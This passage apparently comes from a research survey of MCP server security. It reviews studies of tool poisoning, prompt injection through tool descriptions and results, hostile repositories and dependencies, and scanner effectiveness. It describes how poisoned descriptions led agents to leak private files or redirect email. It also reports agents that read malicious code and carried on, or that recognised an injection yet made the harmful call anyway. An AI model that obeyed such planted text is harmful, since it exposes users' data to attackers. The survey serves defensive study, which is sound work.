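Sometimes an outsider can't see a server's code and has no permission to test it. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16.0%) gave a remote address but no package or source code. The paper's program, MCPSEC, uses only the names, descriptions and parameters of tools to look for those that could carry an attacker's text from an outside source, such as a web page or a comment, into the model's context.

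MCPSEC uses a language model to guess where each tool gets its data and what it returns. Ordinary code assembles these guesses into possible paths. The model then rates each path on four questions: whether an attacker can write to the source, whether the text would arrive intact, whether the output could contain instructions, and whether anything filters it.

The researchers tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular servers, choosing servers with public code so they could check the results. They confirmed by testing that 95 of the tools were vulnerable, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these, a recall of 98.9%. But it flagged 143 of the 177 tools (81%), which makes high recall easier to achieve. At least 66% of those alarms were correct. Whether the other 49 were correct is unknown, partly because some tools were too risky or impractical to test, so the study gives no false-positive rate. A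 simpler method based on the same model raised 98 alarms, of which at least 83% were correct, but it missed 14 of the 95 confirmed tools.

Zhang and colleagues call a tool vulnerable if outside text can reach the model in a form that could carry instructions, whether or not any particular model obeys them. Most tools that return the text of web pages will meet this definition even when they work as intended. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a condition for unsafe invocation than to vulnerable code. A tool can still reduce the risk by returning only the fields a task needs. The researchers read the code of the 143 flagged tools and found that 132 did nothing to filter outside text.

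Descriptions are a much poorer guide to coding mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner, which judged servers from their descriptions and other metadata, on their 260 servers. It flagged 35 of the 130 with known coding flaws and 32 of the 130 without, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. Many descriptions also contain little information. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular projects for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), and 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function.

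### What happens after someone reports a flaw

Shi and colleagues also studied 53 published vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, taken from the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub. Of these, 27 were command injection, nine were path traversal, and six were unauthorized access. Another four could let a malicious web page reach a server on the user's machine. The rest were server-side request forgery (three), SQL injection (two), and code injection (two). An attacker would trigger 40 of the 53 through a tool call.

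Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report and changed about 204 lines across three files. Flaws still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 reports as high priority. In nine cases they replied but didn't fix the flaw, and in three they didn't respond.

Four of the 41 repairs that the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable. For example, the maintainer of Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, added a check to block private network addresses, but the check relied on another project's code and inherited its gaps. Someone who reads an advisory and installs the corrected version may therefore still be exposed.

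### Why the figures disagree

| Survey | Figure | What it measures | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 86.0% | Popular Python repositories with a warning | No reported exploitability rate |
| Huang and colleagues | 65.7% | Analyzed servers with a warning | No check at this stage |
| Huang and colleagues | 13.4% | The same flagged servers as a share of all listings | No check at this stage |
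| Zhang and colleagues | 53.7% | Sampled tools through which outside text can reach a model | Tests of the path, not of a model's response |
| Padilla | 16.4 per 100 | Verified flaws per 100 live servers tested | Harmless tests and manual checks |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 4.1% | Sampled candidate flaws that were exploitable | Manual review |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.27 per 100 | New confirmed flaws per 100 repositories | Exploitation through an agent |

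The two figures from Huang and colleagues describe the same 2,818 servers, and one is nearly five times the other only because their denominators differ. The higher figure excludes servers that the researchers couldn't analyze, while the lower one includes them as if they had no warnings.

The surveys' results also depend on how they selected servers. Projects with more than 100 stars may have more careful developers, but they are also likely to contain more code, which produces more warnings. Sun and colleagues set no minimum number of stars, so their collection probably includes many small experiments. Huang and colleagues could test only servers that started, which favoured some languages. About 86% of Python servers started, compared with 12% of Rust servers.

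How a survey defines a flaw affects its results at least as much. Missing authentication and authorization produced nearly half of the warnings in Kumar and colleagues' survey, whereas Oliveira and Fiser told their models to ignore both. A tool that runs any command it receives counts toward Padilla's total of 687, but Sun and colleagues would exclude it as working properly. Both choices are reasonable given what each survey was meant to measure.

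Two groups of researchers counted different numbers of MCP server flaws in published CVE records. He and colleagues searched for CVE entries on MCP up to February 2026, found 119, and kept 24, of which 11 concerned servers. Shi and colleagues made a nearly identical search in the same month, found 116, and identified 35 flaws in open-source servers alone. He and colleagues dropped 12 entries for incomplete information or for mentioning MCP only in passing. Restoring all 12 would raise their server count to at most 23, so the two groups must also have differed over which entries were about MCP servers.

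Counting only the flaws that a tester managed to exploit excludes false alarms, but it also excludes real flaws that the tester failed to trigger. Surveys of confirmed exploits therefore tend to understate the number of vulnerable servers, while surveys of warnings tend to overstate it. Someone choosing a server can infer little from a single warning, since most popular projects have one, or from the absence of a confirmed flaw.

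### Generated and hand-written servers

None of these surveys separates servers that a generator produced from servers that people wrote. Oliveira and Fiser come closest, because they looked for signs of AI-written code. GitHub's records showed activity by AI coding bots in 8.3% of the repositories. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that AI helped write at least 20% of them, based on features they associate with AI-written code, including emoji, decorative dividers and excessive error handling.

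The two indicators suggest opposite conclusions. Of the repositories with confirmed flaws, 42.6% had the telltale features, which makes AI-written code look riskier than average, but only 3% had bot activity, which makes it look safer. The 20% is also a deliberately cautious estimate, so it isn't a fair baseline for the 42.6%. Project size could explain part of the difference too, since a large project has more places for both flaws and telltale features such as emoji. The figures don't show that AI assistance makes servers less secure, and they are even weaker evidence about generators that work without a human reader.

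In the same survey, one file had 14,764 blocks of defensive code, which Oliveira and Fiser attribute to the automatic conversion of a web API. Generators may therefore leave traces that a future survey could search for. The survey by Shi and colleagues left out projects that create their tool definitions while running, which would exclude a server that converts an API specification each time it starts. People may also generate wrappers for their own use and never publish them, so surveys of public servers would miss them.

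The surveys still give some idea of which flaws to expect. The common ones arise when an argument reaches a shell, a file path or a database without a proper check. A repository generator can turn code with these flaws into a tool, as in the photographer's example. A wrapper for a remote API has less contact with local files and shells, so mistakes in building web addresses, like the one in FastMCP, are more relevant. It is unknown how often generated servers have any of these flaws.

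Repair is likely to be worse for private wrappers. The 37-day average depends on someone reporting the flaw and a maintainer fixing it, but a private wrapper's only maintainer is its user, who may never have read the code.

The code needed for a direct comparison may already exist. The totals in Di and colleagues' study imply that ToolRosella and the engineers both converted at least 63 of the same repositories. Running the same exploit tests on both versions of each repository would show whether the generator adds flaws, removes them, or passes on those in the original code.

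## Experiments: do agents refuse to wrap or install hostile code?

The model in a repository generator has to study a repository before it can write a wrapper for it. If that model noticed malicious code and stopped, every conversion would include an inspection with almost no extra work. Researchers have tested whether models do this, mostly by planting hostile code in copies of real projects.

### Wrapping a hostile repository

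Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran the experiment closest to automatic conversion. They built 371 hostile repositories in three steps:

1. They took eight popular GitHub projects, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a public collection of malicious Python code.
2. A language model judged whether a piece of malicious code would fit into a particular file and, if so, wrote a version of the file with the code disguised as part of the program.
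3. The researchers discarded samples that could do no real harm and put the remaining altered files back into the projects.

They then gave each project to a model as one long text and asked it to package the project as an MCP tool. A second model judged whether the first had refused.

| Model | Refusals out of 371 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 0.27% |
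| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 2.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 4.85% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 | 7.28% |

The true number of refusals may be even lower. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the tool's designer had detected a security issue or included any security design, so a wrapper with an ordinary precaution could count as a refusal. Shao and colleagues compared model judges with human experts in two other experiments, but not in this one.

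The test was also harder than some real cases. Its malicious code was written to escape notice, whereas most of the hostile skills on ClawHub contained plain-text instructions for users to install malware. The models were told to rely mainly on the README and use the code for reference. A generator that instructed its model to read the code carefully might do better, although ToolRosella also uses the README to select what to wrap.

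A Shanghai AI Lab team with some of the same members repeated the test on 11 newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again used 371 cases, but this time the agent searched for a repository and tried to use it. Agents went ahead in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. That implies more refusals than in 2025, but the task and the judge had both changed, so comparing the figures doesn't measure progress.

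### What a safety reminder changes

Shao and colleagues then told some of the models to assess a project's safety before packaging it, and to refuse if it was unsafe. Refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3 235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older Qwen2.5 72B improved much less. Liu and colleagues tried a broader reminder, which told agents to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe, and reported results for ten models:

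| Model | Went ahead by default | Went ahead with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.99% | 2.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.19% | 3.14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.74% | 20.83% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.31% | 60.28% |
| Qwen3-max | 94.14% | 64.54% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.11% | 65.53% |
| Grok-4 | 94.44% | 69.99% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88.35% | 83.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.24% | 86.82% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 88.97% | 89.16% |

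With a reminder, Gemini 3 Pro went from the highest rate to the lowest. Shao and colleagues think that models treat a codebase as safe unless told otherwise, and that a reminder gets them to use their existing ability to look for malicious code. A reminder would therefore do little for a model that can't analyze the code well. If they are right, a model's default behaviour is a poor guide to its ability. MiniMax-M2.1 was the most cautious model by default, but a developer who chose it for that reason would have had a much weaker inspector than Gemini 3 Pro with a reminder.

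The results may also be explained by some models responding to a reminder by refusing almost everything. Neither paper reports how often reminded models refused harmless repositories, so we can't tell how many legitimate conversions the reminder would block. If a reminded model refuses nearly all malicious repositories and only 1% of harmless ones, the reminder is well worth using, but if it refuses 40% of harmless ones, many users will switch the reminder off.

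*SkillShield* (2026), a study of security instructions for coding agents, gives some reason to expect that a reminder to distrust outside code would cause few refusals of harmless work. On 731 harmless programming tasks, refusals averaged 0.11% to 0.14% with rules that mostly named specific command patterns, and up to 1.49% with broader principles drawn from past failures. But these were single replies to ordinary programming requests. Refusals could be more common with a reminder to distrust all outside code, which is broader still, and an unfamiliar repository may give a model more to be suspicious of.

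### Tools that agents write themselves

The model that writes the wrapper can also add flaws of its own. Shao and colleagues tested a similar risk in 25 cases, each aimed at a different kind of coding flaw. The agent first received a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save the code it wrote as an MCP tool. It then received a similar task in which a carelessly written tool would be dangerous, for example because some files in the archive might be extracted outside the folder.

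Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The judge attributed the failures to two causes:

- In 34.5% of all cases the tool itself was flawed, which makes it vulnerable code.
- In 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually because it skipped a check along the way. This is unsafe invocation.

Even a perfect inspection of the saved tools would therefore have addressed only about half of the failures. A separate example shows why. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

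These figures are better supported than those from the repository test, because human experts rejudged the results for two of the models. Their agreement with the model judge was 0.72 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In the 2026 repeat by Liu and colleagues, unsafe outcomes ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43%. Some of the drop may come from how unsafe outcomes were defined, since Liu and colleagues counted a case only if the agent reused its stored tool. They also didn't separate flawed tools from unsafe use.

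The safety reminder helped much less here. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate stayed at 40%, although the reminder had almost stopped it from adopting hostile repositories. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 56% to 16%, but no other model improved by more than 16 percentage points, and Kimi K2's rate rose from 40% to 52%. With 25 cases, that rise is three extra failures, which could be chance. A reminder that leads a model to reject hostile repositories doesn't necessarily make it better at finding its own mistakes.

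The same problem affects tools meant to improve safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) found that safety checks agents wrote for themselves could contain unsafe code. It recommends verifying these checks independently before reusing them.

### Installing what the project asks for

Malicious code may also arrive in a package that the repository depends on. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the attacker edits only a project's setup files or documentation, and a coding agent receives a plain request to install the project. The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installation.

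The table adds up the results for all nine combinations:

| What was wrong | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the project's own configuration file | 270 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a real name | 217 of 270 |
| Private package server that also offers a fake version of a public package | 55 of 90 |
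| Untrusted server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted server mentioned only in the list of packages | 25 of 90 |
| Untrusted server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Agents caught 92% of the suspicious package names in these tests but only 35% of the suspicious package sources. The paper suggests that this is because models have seen misspelled package names in many security warnings, whereas companies routinely use extra package servers for legitimate reasons. The low detection rate for sources is a problem for a generator that installs whatever a repository's dependency files specify, because those files can name the server as well as the package.

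The harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted server in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code when the server was on the same machine, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern when the server was on the internet, catching it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. A model's refusal rate in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how often it would refuse in a tool generator that runs it differently.

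When Opus 4.8 refused to install from the local server, it had first done its own static inspection by downloading the package without installing it, unpacking it and reading the code. Sonnet 4.6 could recognize the same attack but usually didn't check for it. In a follow-up test, it installed the malicious package in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time, but the code had already run.

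These results support the idea that models can detect unsafe dependencies but don't do so by default, and they show that the effect of a reminder can be narrow. Three models in the Codex harness never caught the server hidden in the package list without a security prompt, but caught it in 93% of runs with a detailed prompt about sources. The same prompt did not improve detection of packages with known vulnerabilities. A prompt about versions raised Sonnet 4.6's detection of one such package from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

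The few harmless projects tested produced no false warnings, but these tests appear to have used the ordinary request, so it is again unknown whether the security prompts cause false warnings. The paper also tested most kinds of attack with a single example, and other examples might be easier or harder to spot.

### Running the code

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent works inside a hostile repository. They planted secret-stealing code in 20 real projects and gave the Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task over 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if the secret reached the researchers' server, so the measure doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

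| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Generators have to install a project and run tests, which are the two riskiest tasks. However, they usually write their own tests, whereas Zhu and colleagues hid the hostile code among the project's existing tests.

The agents often read the malicious file and carried on with the task. In a more detailed comparison of cases where the agent had read the file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time when the task was running tests, and the agent raised an alarm only 11.3% of the time. When the task was installation, the attack succeeded 26.4% of the time and the agent raised an alarm 35.7% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat a setup file as something to check but a test file as something to run.

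Security rules made agents raise more alarms but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the alarms came too late. Reminders had a large effect in the wrapping experiments, but there agents mostly had to decide about a repository before it could do harm. Code2MCP installs dependencies before analysis, so a refusal there could also come too late.

An attack can also fail without the agent noticing. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents based on Gemini and Qwen with hostile instructions hidden in skills. The attack failed in 843 of 5,629 runs, but the agent explicitly refused in only 112 of those failed runs. In some of the others, it just continued with the user's task. A slightly different task might have led the same agent to follow the hidden instructions, so a conversion without incident is poor evidence that the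 model checked anything.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have since been replaced, and nobody appears to have repeated the 371-repository test on models from the second half of 2026. Two recent studies examine related behavior.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether assistants use the evidence that some projects publish about where their software came from, such as digital signatures. The study used six research projects of the kind that scientific generators convert. Assistants opened such evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials, and never ran a command to verify it. Requiring approval for each command made no real difference. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 also ran no verification commands in a smaller set of 216 trials. The study shows that assistants rarely check a program's origin, but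 it did not test whether they would recognize an attack, because none of the projects contained hostile code.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested which package versions agents choose. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), which can leave a project with flaws that a later release has fixed. Thirty of those 42 runs involved GitHub Actions, which automates tasks in a repository, and there the agent relied on its memory. In the other 116 runs, where it could often look up the latest version with a command, it chose an outdated one 12 times.

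A program that blocked outdated versions and told the agent which one to use corrected 39 of 42 cases, so a fixed rule can change what an agent does even when its own judgment doesn't. But the rule checks only a version's age, and the newest release can be the dangerous one. An agent that insisted on the latest version of postmark-mcp would have installed the copy that forwarded the user's email to a stranger.

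## Experiments: do poisoned tool descriptions work?

The experiments in the last section used hostile code, but tool poisoning can work without it if the agent's model obeys instructions planted in a tool's description. Researchers have measured how often dozens of models obey such instructions.

### How a description becomes an instruction

The model reads text from a server's author in three places: the tool's description when it decides what to do, the parameter descriptions when it fills in a call, and the result after the tool has run. Only hostile text in the descriptions is strictly tool poisoning, because a result isn't metadata, but some experiments cover all three.

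Most developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. A framework could check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, but Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of 11 widely used frameworks and found that none checked the descriptions' content.

The model then receives the user's request, the application's rules and the tool definitions as one text. MCP doesn't mark which sentences explain a tool and which are instructions, and honest descriptions contain both. Developers train models to follow these instructions because an agent that ignored them would use its tools badly. In April 2025 Willison wrote that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). More recent measurements show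 that this is no longer true of every model.

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025 with two demonstrations on the coding application Cursor. In one, a tool for adding numbers had an extra text parameter. The tool's description included instructions to fill this parameter with the contents of private files, and the agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but didn't show the parameter's full value.

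In the other demonstration, the agent never had to call the poisoned tool. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trustworthy one for sending email and a hostile one that appeared only to add numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about email. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it used the trustworthy tool but sent the message to the attacker's address.

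This works because the client loads every tool's description into the same context, whether or not the task needs the tool. One poisoned description can therefore affect calls to all the other tools. The activity log may show only calls to trusted tools, and in that case the user can't identify the poisoned one from it. Invariant Labs also pointed out that a server can change a description after the user has approved it (covered in a later section).

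### From documentation to description

In both demonstrations, the attacker wrote the server. When a generator builds the server, the hostile text could instead come from the material it converts. AutoMCP would probably copy that text unchanged. ToolRosella uses a model to write its own descriptions, so it could drop, reword or keep the text.

No published study appears to have tested this route from end to end by putting hostile text into documentation or a specification, running a generator and giving the finished tool to an agent. The success rates below were measured with the hostile text already in the tool description. The rate for the whole route would probably be lower if the generator rewrites descriptions, but nobody knows by how much.

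The closest thing to such a test comes from work on a defence. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding the tool author's description and having a model write a new one from the tool's code. Comments and even names in the code can mislead that model, so a program first deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words. After the model writes the new description, the program runs the tool to check the description's claims.

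On 208 tasks, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the original descriptions and 87.7% with new ones. Ye and colleagues also tested seven publicly known poisoned tools, and none of the hostile or misleading wording survived. In a harder test, a model renamed functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool more attractive than the unaltered version. Agents chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect, and the rate didn't rise over the rounds.

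That last test measures only which tool an agent picks, not whether it obeys a planted command. The study assumes that existing filters will catch explicit commands hidden in code. The method also needs the source code, so it doesn't work for web APIs whose vendors keep the code private.

### The first large benchmark

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of tool poisoning. They added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total, and gave models ordinary requests in 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the model proposed using a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, such as reading a private key when the user had only asked for a new file.

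Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, changed a parameter in a call that the user wanted anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases.

When an attack failed, the model usually carried on with the user's task, but in 18.9% of failures it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these attempts as failed attacks because they are easier to notice. Such a call could still do harm if the tool also contained malicious code.

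More capable models were often easier to manipulate. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four model sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions.

The benchmark recorded the calls that models proposed but did not carry them out, so it can't show whether any data would have reached an attacker.

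### Watching for the stolen data

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the software company Dynatrace, let the agent's tool calls run. In each test, the agent had access to two servers. A legitimate server offered tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned text. A shared folder held a planted secret, and the user's request was harmless. A separate web server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address.

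They tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups, which were the 11 frameworks plus OpenAI's API with no framework. Of the 9,720 combinations, they skipped 268, mostly because some frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9%. The rate would be between 22.4% and 24.9% if the errors were included, depending on how many were counted as successful attacks.

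These successes rest on three levels of evidence:

| What the researchers observed | Combinations | Share of successes | Share of all judged combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the recording server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request arrived without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call that served the attack, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

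The last row is stronger evidence than it looks because in 1,067 of those cases the agent called a tool on the hostile server. The server only logged calls in this experiment, but a real attacker running it would have received whatever they contained, though a call could count without containing the secret. In another 290 cases, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing over the network. The 2.8% is therefore a minimum for data theft, while the 22.9% measures how often an agent did at least part of what the attacker wanted.

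When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. If a particular description works once against a user's model and framework, it will probably work again, so neither of the earlier figures is the chance that an attack will work on a particular day.

### Differences between models

The table shows nine of the 18 models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
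|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor. Neither a model's age nor its capability explains the pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company invests in safety training, but their experiment couldn't test this directly.

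A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is cautious. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time here. The attacks and the scoring differed, and possibly the version of the model too. But this experiment also required working tool calls, so a model that rarely managed to make one would have a low rate even if it weren't cautious. The researchers didn't measure how often agents completed the user's task when there was no attack, so their results can't show whether a low rate came from caution or from failure to use the tools correctly.

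Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, so it recognized many of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 also identified the text as a prompt injection in four of its ten failures, but it made the harmful call anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that testers should check what an agent did. A tester who read only the model's comments would have marked all four as safe.

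### Differences between frameworks and applications

Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine, OpenAI's interface without a framework, had a rate of 25.3%, so the other eight gave no measurable protection on average. The framework could still matter for an individual model, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine.

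The other three set-ups differed for reasons that had nothing to do with inspecting descriptions:

- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the poisoned descriptions requested.
- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the hostile server reused a legitimate tool's name.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as code. The researchers think this bypasses safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

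When two tools had the same name, five of the frameworks, including smolagents, would have failed or dropped one of them. To keep the tests running, the researchers' own code kept the hostile tool. In ordinary use, name clashes might therefore protect some of these frameworks by accident, making their attack success rates lower than in the tests.

Huang and colleagues, who compiled the list of 57 MCP threats, tested finished applications instead of frameworks. In November 2025 they tried four poisoned tools on each of seven applications. They rated 16 of the 28 results safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests. Five of the seven applications didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially. In their March 2026 paper, they argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model.

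The results don't establish this, because the applications didn't all run the same model. For example, Cursor used its default selection, while Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper also attributes several of the safe results to the model refusing. Two other safe results came from text-only applications that couldn't display the deceptive link the attack was supposed to create.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *MCPSECBENCH*. They ran their prompt injection test 15 times each on Claude Desktop, where it never succeeded, and on Cursor, where it always did. The two applications again ran different models.

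Applications could make a large difference even if frameworks make little difference on average, because an application can add approval dialogs, warnings and its own instructions to the model, while a framework mostly passes text along. Cline, for instance, warned the user about the tool that tried to read private files. Testing the same models in every application would show how much such features contribute.

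### Scanning the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a simple defence that no framework in their study had. When a server connects, their scanner uses fixed patterns instead of a model to check each tool description for command-like phrasing, encoded text and unusual length.

The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, a recall of 44.4%. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The search for commands caught all 20 scenarios. The other two checks caught no others and added three false alarms.

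Six of the nine false alarms came from harmless descriptions that mentioned a related tool, for example to recommend that tool for a different job. Such advice helps a model choose the right tool, so developers can't simply remove it to pass a scan. If the same rate applied to the 6,768 tools that AutoMCP produced after filtering, a reviewer would face nearly 490 false alarms.

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the hostile text was in tool results, which don't exist yet when the scanner runs. Catching it would require a second check each time a tool returns something. In others, the hostile text was in the description but didn't match the scanner's patterns, and a better scanner might recognize more of it. The next section covers the scanners people use, as well as malicious code behind a harmless description, which no metadata scan can find.

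### The dispute over who must defend

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, and all five were rejected. The reports covered several related weaknesses, and only the one about Haystack was specifically about tool poisoning. The organizations gave these reasons:

- The maintainers of MCP's development kit answered a report about tools that change after approval. They wrote that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls", which makes it the agent application's job.
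- LangChain, the most downloaded of the 11 frameworks, rejected two reports. It expects its library to pass on information exactly as the server provides it, and wrote that "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".
- Microsoft, responding about its AutoGen framework, wrote that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes servers as trusted.
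- deepset, the company behind Haystack, called the problem "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability". It expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside API, and promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli reply that this leaves nobody responsible. Each organization relies on someone else, so the only remaining defense is the model's own resistance, which no provider guarantees and any update could change. They also consider it unrealistic to trust servers that people install from public registries. They think a framework could easily record each description, warn when it changes and scan it for obvious commands, although their test shows that scanning alone would miss more than half of the scenarios.

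Microsoft's argument is convincing for a hostile server on the user's own computer, because whoever controls that server can usually steal files directly, without a poisoned description. It is less convincing for a remote server, whose owner can reach the user's files only through the agent.

It fails for a server that a generator built from poisoned documentation. The attacker controls only a sentence, and the server belongs to the honest user who generated it. Following deepset's advice would mean reading every description the generator copied or wrote, which is the work automatic conversion was supposed to save.

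### Attackers who adapt

The 45 scenarios build on published techniques and are the same for every model. Companies can train their models on published attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect this. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% rate is good evidence that it resists known kinds of attack, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.

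In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against an attacker of this sort, made up of a team of AI agents. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios, but the full budget of up to 320 attempts in only 66. None of the other six models withstood the full budget in more than ten. Gemini 4 Argon's apparent robustness depended on the attacker, since it had withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario against a weaker attacking model.

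These rates don't apply directly to poisoned descriptions. The hostile text was in tool results, the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and Kurakin and colleagues had turned off the protections that normally surround Gemini models. They tested no Claude models, so how Fable 5 would fare is unknown.

Separate defences have the same weakness. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could adjust to them. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable, which makes the increase look larger than it would across all cases. The pattern-based scanner's 20 detections out of 45 come from fixed scenarios too, and nobody has reported how many it would catch if the attacker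 could adjust the text to evade it.

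## Tests of scanners: what they catch and what they miss

Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern-matching scanner read only tool descriptions. The scanners that marketplaces and developers use also read code, and some run the software or ask a language model to judge it. Researchers have tested more than 20 of them on collections of malicious and harmless tools. Most of these tests used agent skills, so their results apply only partly to converted repositories.

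### What each kind of scanner reads

| Type | What it reads | How it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Files of any kind | Looks for text or byte sequences from known malware | VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products |
| Static rules | Source code, sometimes instructions too | Looks for risky patterns, or traces data to risky operations | Bandit, for Python code |
| Model-based judge | Code, instructions and stated purpose together | A language model assesses whether the behaviour fits the purpose | AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent |
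| Sandbox run | Records of commands, file changes and network traffic | Compares what happened with a list of suspicious actions | The middle stage of a research system described below |
| Hybrid | The results of two or more of these methods | Merges the results, or lets a model weigh them | Cisco's Skill Scanner with its optional model switched on |

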